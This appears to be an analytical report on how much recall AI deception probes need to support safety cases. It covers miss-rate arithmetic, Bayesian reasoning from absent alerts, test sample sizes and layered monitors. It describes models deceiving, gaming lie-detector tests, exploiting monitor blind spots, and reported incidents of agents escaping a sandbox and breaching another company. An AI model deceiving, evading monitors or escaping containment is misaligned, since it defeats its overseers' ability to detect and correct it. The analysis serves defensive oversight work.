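A low false-positive rate keeps a monitor's workload manageable, but a developer who cites a deception probe as evidence of safety relies on its recall. A safety case might use a probe to argue that very few deceptive acts go unflagged, that a model which keeps deceiving will eventually set off an alert, or that a particular answer is probably honest because it set off none. The recall needed ranges from about 20 percent to more than 99.9 percent, depending on the argument.

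### Few deceptive acts go unflagged

A probe misses a share 1 − R of deceptive items, so in N transcripts with a base rate of π

expected misses = πN(1 − R)

The false-positive rate, F, does not appear in this formula. Suppose a dangerous kind of deception occurs in one transcript in a million. The company with a million transcripts a day would expect one case a day, or 365 a year. To expect fewer than one miss a year, it needs recall above 364/365, or about 99.7 percent.

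| Recall | Misses a year if one transcript in a million is deceptive | Misses a year if one in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 292 | 29,200 |
| 73% | 99 | 9,855 |
| 95% | 18 | 1,825 |
| 99% | 3.7 | 365 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 37 |

An average of one miss a year leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one miss in any year. For a 95 percent chance of a year with no misses, recall would have to be about 99.99 percent. The best result on long agent runs, 92 percent, is far below that.

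The company can also reduce misses by making deception rarer. OpenAI's training against scheming cut o3's covert actions in tests from 13 to 0.4 percent. A probe would need a recall of about 97 percent to reduce unflagged deception as much. A company that used both the training and a probe might gain less than it expected, because the deception that survives such training could be harder to detect.

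An alert that someone wrongly dismisses is also a miss. If a probe, a second check and a human reviewer each miss 0.3 percent of the deception that reaches them, the whole process has a recall of 99.1 percent and misses about three cases a year.

### Catching a model that deceives repeatedly

A probe with low recall may still expose a model that deceives many times, because one confirmed alert is enough to start an investigation. If the probe has an independent chance R of flagging each of k deceptive acts,

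chance of at least one alert = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

With a recall of 20 percent, the chance of at least one alert reaches 96 percent after 14 deceptive acts. With a recall of 5 percent, it takes 59 acts to reach 95 percent. On average, the model deceives undetected (1 − R)/R times before the first alert, where R is the recall. That is 4 times at a recall of 20 percent and 19 times at 5 percent. This may be acceptable if the harm builds up slowly, as when a model slightly exaggerates the quality of its code in every report. But later chances to catch the model don't protect against a single lie that does irreversible damage.

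Dangerous models may deceive more than once. Cooney and colleagues argue that the worst forms of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, so that it can follow a coherent strategy across separate conversations. Each of those conversations would give a probe another chance to detect deception.

But the chances may not be independent. A probe that misses a lie once will probably miss it again if the model repeats it in similar words. In the extreme case, the probe detects some kinds of deception and always misses others. The table compares three probes, each with an average recall of 20 percent, assuming that each model uses only one kind of deception.

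| How recall varies between kinds of deception | Caught after 1 act | After 5 acts | After 14 acts | After 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every kind | 20% | 67% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 40% for half of the kinds, 0% for the rest | 20% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% for a fifth of the kinds, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A benchmark that reports only average recall cannot distinguish these probes. Actual results are closer to the lower rows than to the top one, since the axial probe described earlier caught 94 percent of one model organism's lies and 5 percent of another's.

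Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic can help catch kinds of deception that a probe misses. OpenAI's internal monitoring system uses probes to detect signs of misalignment, including deception. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends a random 5 percent of unflagged traffic to a language model for review. If the language model detected all the deception in its sample, a kind that the probes always missed would have a 5 percent chance of being caught each time it occurred, and a 95 percent chance of being caught at least once in 59 occurrences.

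The calculation also assumes that someone examines every alert. Suppose the probe flags each deceptive act with 20 percent probability, and the company's reviewers read a random 500 of its roughly 10,000 daily alerts. Each act then has only a 1 percent chance of reaching a reviewer. After 14 acts, the chance that a reviewer has seen at least one is 13 percent instead of 96 percent.

### What the absence of an alert shows

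An investigator might want to use a probe to clear a model of suspicion. Bayes' rule works for the absence of an alert as it does for an alert:

odds of deception after no alert = prior odds × (1 − R) / (1 − F)

Suppose an answer has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, perhaps because it conflicts with something the model said earlier. The table shows how that probability changes for probes with different error rates.

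| Recall | False-positive rate | Probability of deception after an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 96% | 8.2% |

An alert is convincing only if the false-positive rate is low, while the absence of an alert is convincing only if recall is high, and there the false-positive rate hardly matters. A probe with 20 percent recall can therefore give good reason to investigate the answers it flags, but almost no reason to trust the rest. Tightening the threshold to make alerts more convincing lowers recall, which makes the absence of an alert less convincing.

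Asking more questions can make up for low recall if the probe's errors are independent. With a recall of 20 percent, 14 answers without an alert lower the probability that the model is deceiving from 10 percent to 0.6 percent, the same as one answer without an alert from a probe with 95 percent recall. But if the model's deception is equally likely to be a kind the probe detects with 40 percent recall or a kind it never detects, as in the second row of the earlier table, 14 answers without an alert lower the probability only to 6 percent. Further questions barely help, because the first 14 answers have already ruled out most of the detectable deception.

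The absence of an alert matters as evidence mainly in audits and investigations, where there is already serious suspicion. In ordinary traffic, deception is so rare that an unflagged transcript is almost certainly honest, whatever the probe's recall.

### How many test cases it takes to demonstrate recall

If a probe catches all n deceptive test cases, the 95 percent lower limit on its recall is the value of R at which Rⁿ = 0.05. The table shows how many independent cases a developer needs to demonstrate a given recall at that confidence.

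| Recall to demonstrate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

A probe that meets the requirement can still fail the test. A probe with a true recall of 97 percent has a 17 percent chance of catching all 59 cases. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a probe needs a true recall of about 99.6 percent.

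In the example of one deceptive transcript in a million, the probe would have to catch about 1,100 deceptive transcripts without a miss to demonstrate 99.7 percent recall. The company's traffic would contain that many in three years, but its staff would have to find them without the probe, because the cases it found would include none that it missed. Developers therefore have to test on deception they produce themselves, by instructing, pressuring or training models to deceive.

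These sample sizes hold only if the test cases resemble the deception that the developer fears. Recall varies so much between model organisms that 3,000 lies from ten of them may be closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a probe can detect at least 95 percent of the kinds of deception that matter, a developer would need to test it on 59 kinds drawn at random from all of those kinds, and nobody has a list to draw from. Cooney and colleagues' organisms have seven kinds of hidden behaviour.

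In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue from a detector's miss rate to a claim about a model's beliefs, and they identify several gaps in the argument. One is that testing the detector is circular. To count a test statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests may therefore leave out lies that no method can detect, which might be the most dangerous.

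Another gap is that measured recall could be too high if a capable model realises that researchers are testing a lie detector, lies obviously during the test and saves subtler lies for deployment. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection. They think it may be easier to deal with than other deliberate underperformance, because researchers can check whether a model has evaded a detector.

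The test organisms may also be easier to catch than a real deceptive model, because the people who build them have much less computing power and data than frontier model developers. Recall measured before a model is trained against a probe may not hold afterward.

Real incidents would be better test cases, but there are few of them. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, the live system took 15 minutes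 to flag a model that had reached the internet during training.

Two detections out of two, treated as a sample, would show only that recall is above 22 percent. Even that figure is generous, because OpenAI might not know about the September case if its monitors had missed it. The replay alone supports a recall above 5 percent, and it tested the system on an incident that OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system. The speed of both detections is useful information, but neither case is much evidence of how often the system misses something.

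### Weak and strong hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector can be one of many tools for auditing a model. Moderate accuracy is enough for this, and a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, can still give auditors something to follow up. The *strong hope* is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. One of their examples is the claim that there is less than a 5 percent probability that a model believes it has a goal to self-exfiltrate (copy itself out of its developer's control).

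They conclude that the weak hope is plausible and the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods. After they tuned the training data and design of their probes for GLM-5.1, the best single-layer detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which they consider too low for the strong hope. At a false-positive rate of one percent, that implies a recall of 83 percent. Suppose auditors think there is a 50 percent chance that the model believes it has the goal. If they ask the model, it says no, and the probe raises no alert, that probability falls to about 15 percent. To get it below 5 percent with one question, the probe would need a recall of about 95 percent.

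That calculation uses recall on lies the model was prompted to tell. On models trained to lie, the better of their two probes had an implied recall of about 31 percent, so getting no alert from it would lower the probability only from 50 percent to 41 percent. The axial probe had a median recall of 40 percent on similar models, so getting no alert from it would lower the probability to 38 percent.

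The recall needed to meet the 95 percent standard also depends heavily on the prior. If the auditors start from a 10 percent probability instead of 50 percent, a recall of 53 percent is enough to lower that probability below 5 percent. A developer could thus meet the standard with a mediocre probe by assuming that the model is probably fine, so a safety case would have to defend that assumption separately. A stricter standard leaves less room for this, since the probe would need a recall above 99 percent to lower the probability from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

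Even a perfect lie detector could also miss a model's goal, because a model can have a goal without knowing it. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective but no when asked whether it had a secret one. It also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which was not part of its training. If such a model denies its real objective because it is unaware of it, the denial is an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

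Partly for this reason, Cooney and colleagues see a case for auditing directly for unwanted goals and behaviour, which is closer to the weak hope. They still focus on the strong hope, because knowing what a model believes could help explain a dangerous action. The action might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but a model that also knew it had a harmful goal would be more likely to try again. Progress toward the strong hope would also help with the weak one.

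### What safety cases and developers ask of monitors

The literature on safety cases sets standards for the whole safety argument, so the recall required of a probe has to be derived from those standards. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic said that a case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

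To turn such a limit into a recall, a developer needs to estimate how dangerous a miss is. Let c be the chance that an unflagged deceptive act causes a catastrophe. When the total risk is small, it is roughly

yearly risk = (deceptive acts a year) × (1 − R) × c

Suppose there are 365 dangerous deceptive acts a year and the developer will accept a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in 1,000. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, recall must be at least 99.7 percent. If one miss in 100,000 does, a recall of 73 percent is enough. The requirement therefore depends on the other limits on the damage a deceptive model can do, such as restrictions on its access to the internet or to production systems.

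OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026 set targets for coverage and speed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), probes check the activations at every token, and automated investigators examine what the probes flag. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rules apply to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

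Coverage matters because deception in unmonitored traffic is always missed. If a monitor covers 80 percent of the traffic and catches 90 percent of the deception there, its overall recall is 72 percent. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Diario TI reports that the attack began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. The monitors' effective recall in those evaluations was therefore zero.

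The 30-minute rule also limits how many false positives a team can handle. If a team receives more serious alerts than it can investigate in time, it has to pause harmless work or stop following the rule. Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of alerts, but it would also lower recall, which the speed and coverage targets don't measure.

OpenAI addressed recall more directly in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 29, 2026. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the document recommends live monitoring "with high recall" for misaligned actions, along with alerts that page someone on call and automatically pause the run. The newspaper gives no figure for "high". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an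 "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

No developer appears to have published a minimum recall for a deception monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) does list ways to test its monitors: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. Simulated attacks can provide enough cases to estimate recall precisely, though they may not resemble real misbehaviour. Audits use real behaviour but find few serious cases.

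Researchers disagree on whether papers about detectors should state the balance they intend between false positives and false negatives. In February 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI asked about 25 researchers to vote on principles for evaluating deception detection. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that seven voted to make documenting this balance essential, five called it nice to have and two chose neither. One participant suggested requiring it for methods in use but not for research papers.

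The participants agreed more about testing a method on data unlike its training data, which 12 of 15 voters considered essential. They also thought that a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety, needs more rigorous evidence than a paper about a new technique. By that standard, a developer who cites a probe's recall in a system card should also give its false-positive rate, the number of test cases and the kinds of deception they contain.

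### A modest probe as one layer among several

Supporters of probes can reply that no single safeguard has to be nearly perfect. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them, and that it judges whether the combination is sufficient. A probe also costs far less to run than a monitor that reads the text.

How much a modest probe helps depends on how the company combines it with the other layers and on which lies it catches. Suppose a language model reads all of the traffic and catches 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts a day. The company adds a probe with a recall of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and reviewers read anything that either monitor flags. If the two monitors miss deception independently, the probe finds two of the ten transcripts that the language model missed. If the probe catches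 only lies that are visible in the text, it may find none. If it is especially good at catching lies that leave no trace in the text, it could find all ten.

The useful measurement is therefore the probe's recall on deception that the other monitors miss, which may be higher or lower than its overall recall. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms are a poor test of this because all of their lies are visible in the model's reasoning, so they include no deception that only a probe might catch.

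The extra cases the probe finds are also expensive. It produces up to about 10,000 additional false alarms a day, which take 833 hours to read. If it finds two more cases a day, each takes about 417 hours of reading, or 25,000 dollars at the earlier hourly rate. If it found all ten, each would cost about 5,000 dollars. Reading 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a day would turn up one of the missed cases about every ten days, so even at two finds a day, reading the probe's alerts is 20 times as efficient. An automated second check on the alerts would cut the cost.

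The same probe would do harm as a gate, where the language model reads only what the probe passes on. If the probe has a recall of R, the language model catches a share R₂ of the deception it reads, and it also gets a random 5 percent of unflagged traffic, then

overall recall = (R + 0.05 × (1 − R)) × R₂

With R at 20 percent and R₂ at 90 percent, overall recall is about 22 percent, compared with 90 percent if the language model read every transcript. The company would save much computing power but miss 78 deceptive transcripts a day instead of 10. A gate needs high recall, but its false-positive rate can be fairly high if the next layer uses little enough computing power.

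OpenAI's system seems to allow for this. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company designed its probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass the probes and go straight to the language-model reviewer, so a probe's miss cannot keep any of that work from being reviewed.

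Adding monitors does not remove a blind spot that they all share. Suppose three monitors each catch 70 percent of deceptive acts and reviewers read every alert. If the monitors' misses are independent, 2.7 percent of deceptive acts get past all three. But if 5 percent of deceptive acts are invisible to every monitor, and misses are independent on the rest, 6.7 percent get past all three. To expect fewer than one miss a year out of 365 deceptive acts, the company would need a shared blind spot of less than 0.3 percent, however many monitors it added.

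Restricting what a model can do avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to recognise deception. In the earlier risk calculation, if tighter restrictions lowered the chance that a miss causes a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the recall needed would fall from 99.7 to 73 percent. The developer would then need evidence for both the restrictions and the probe. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models.
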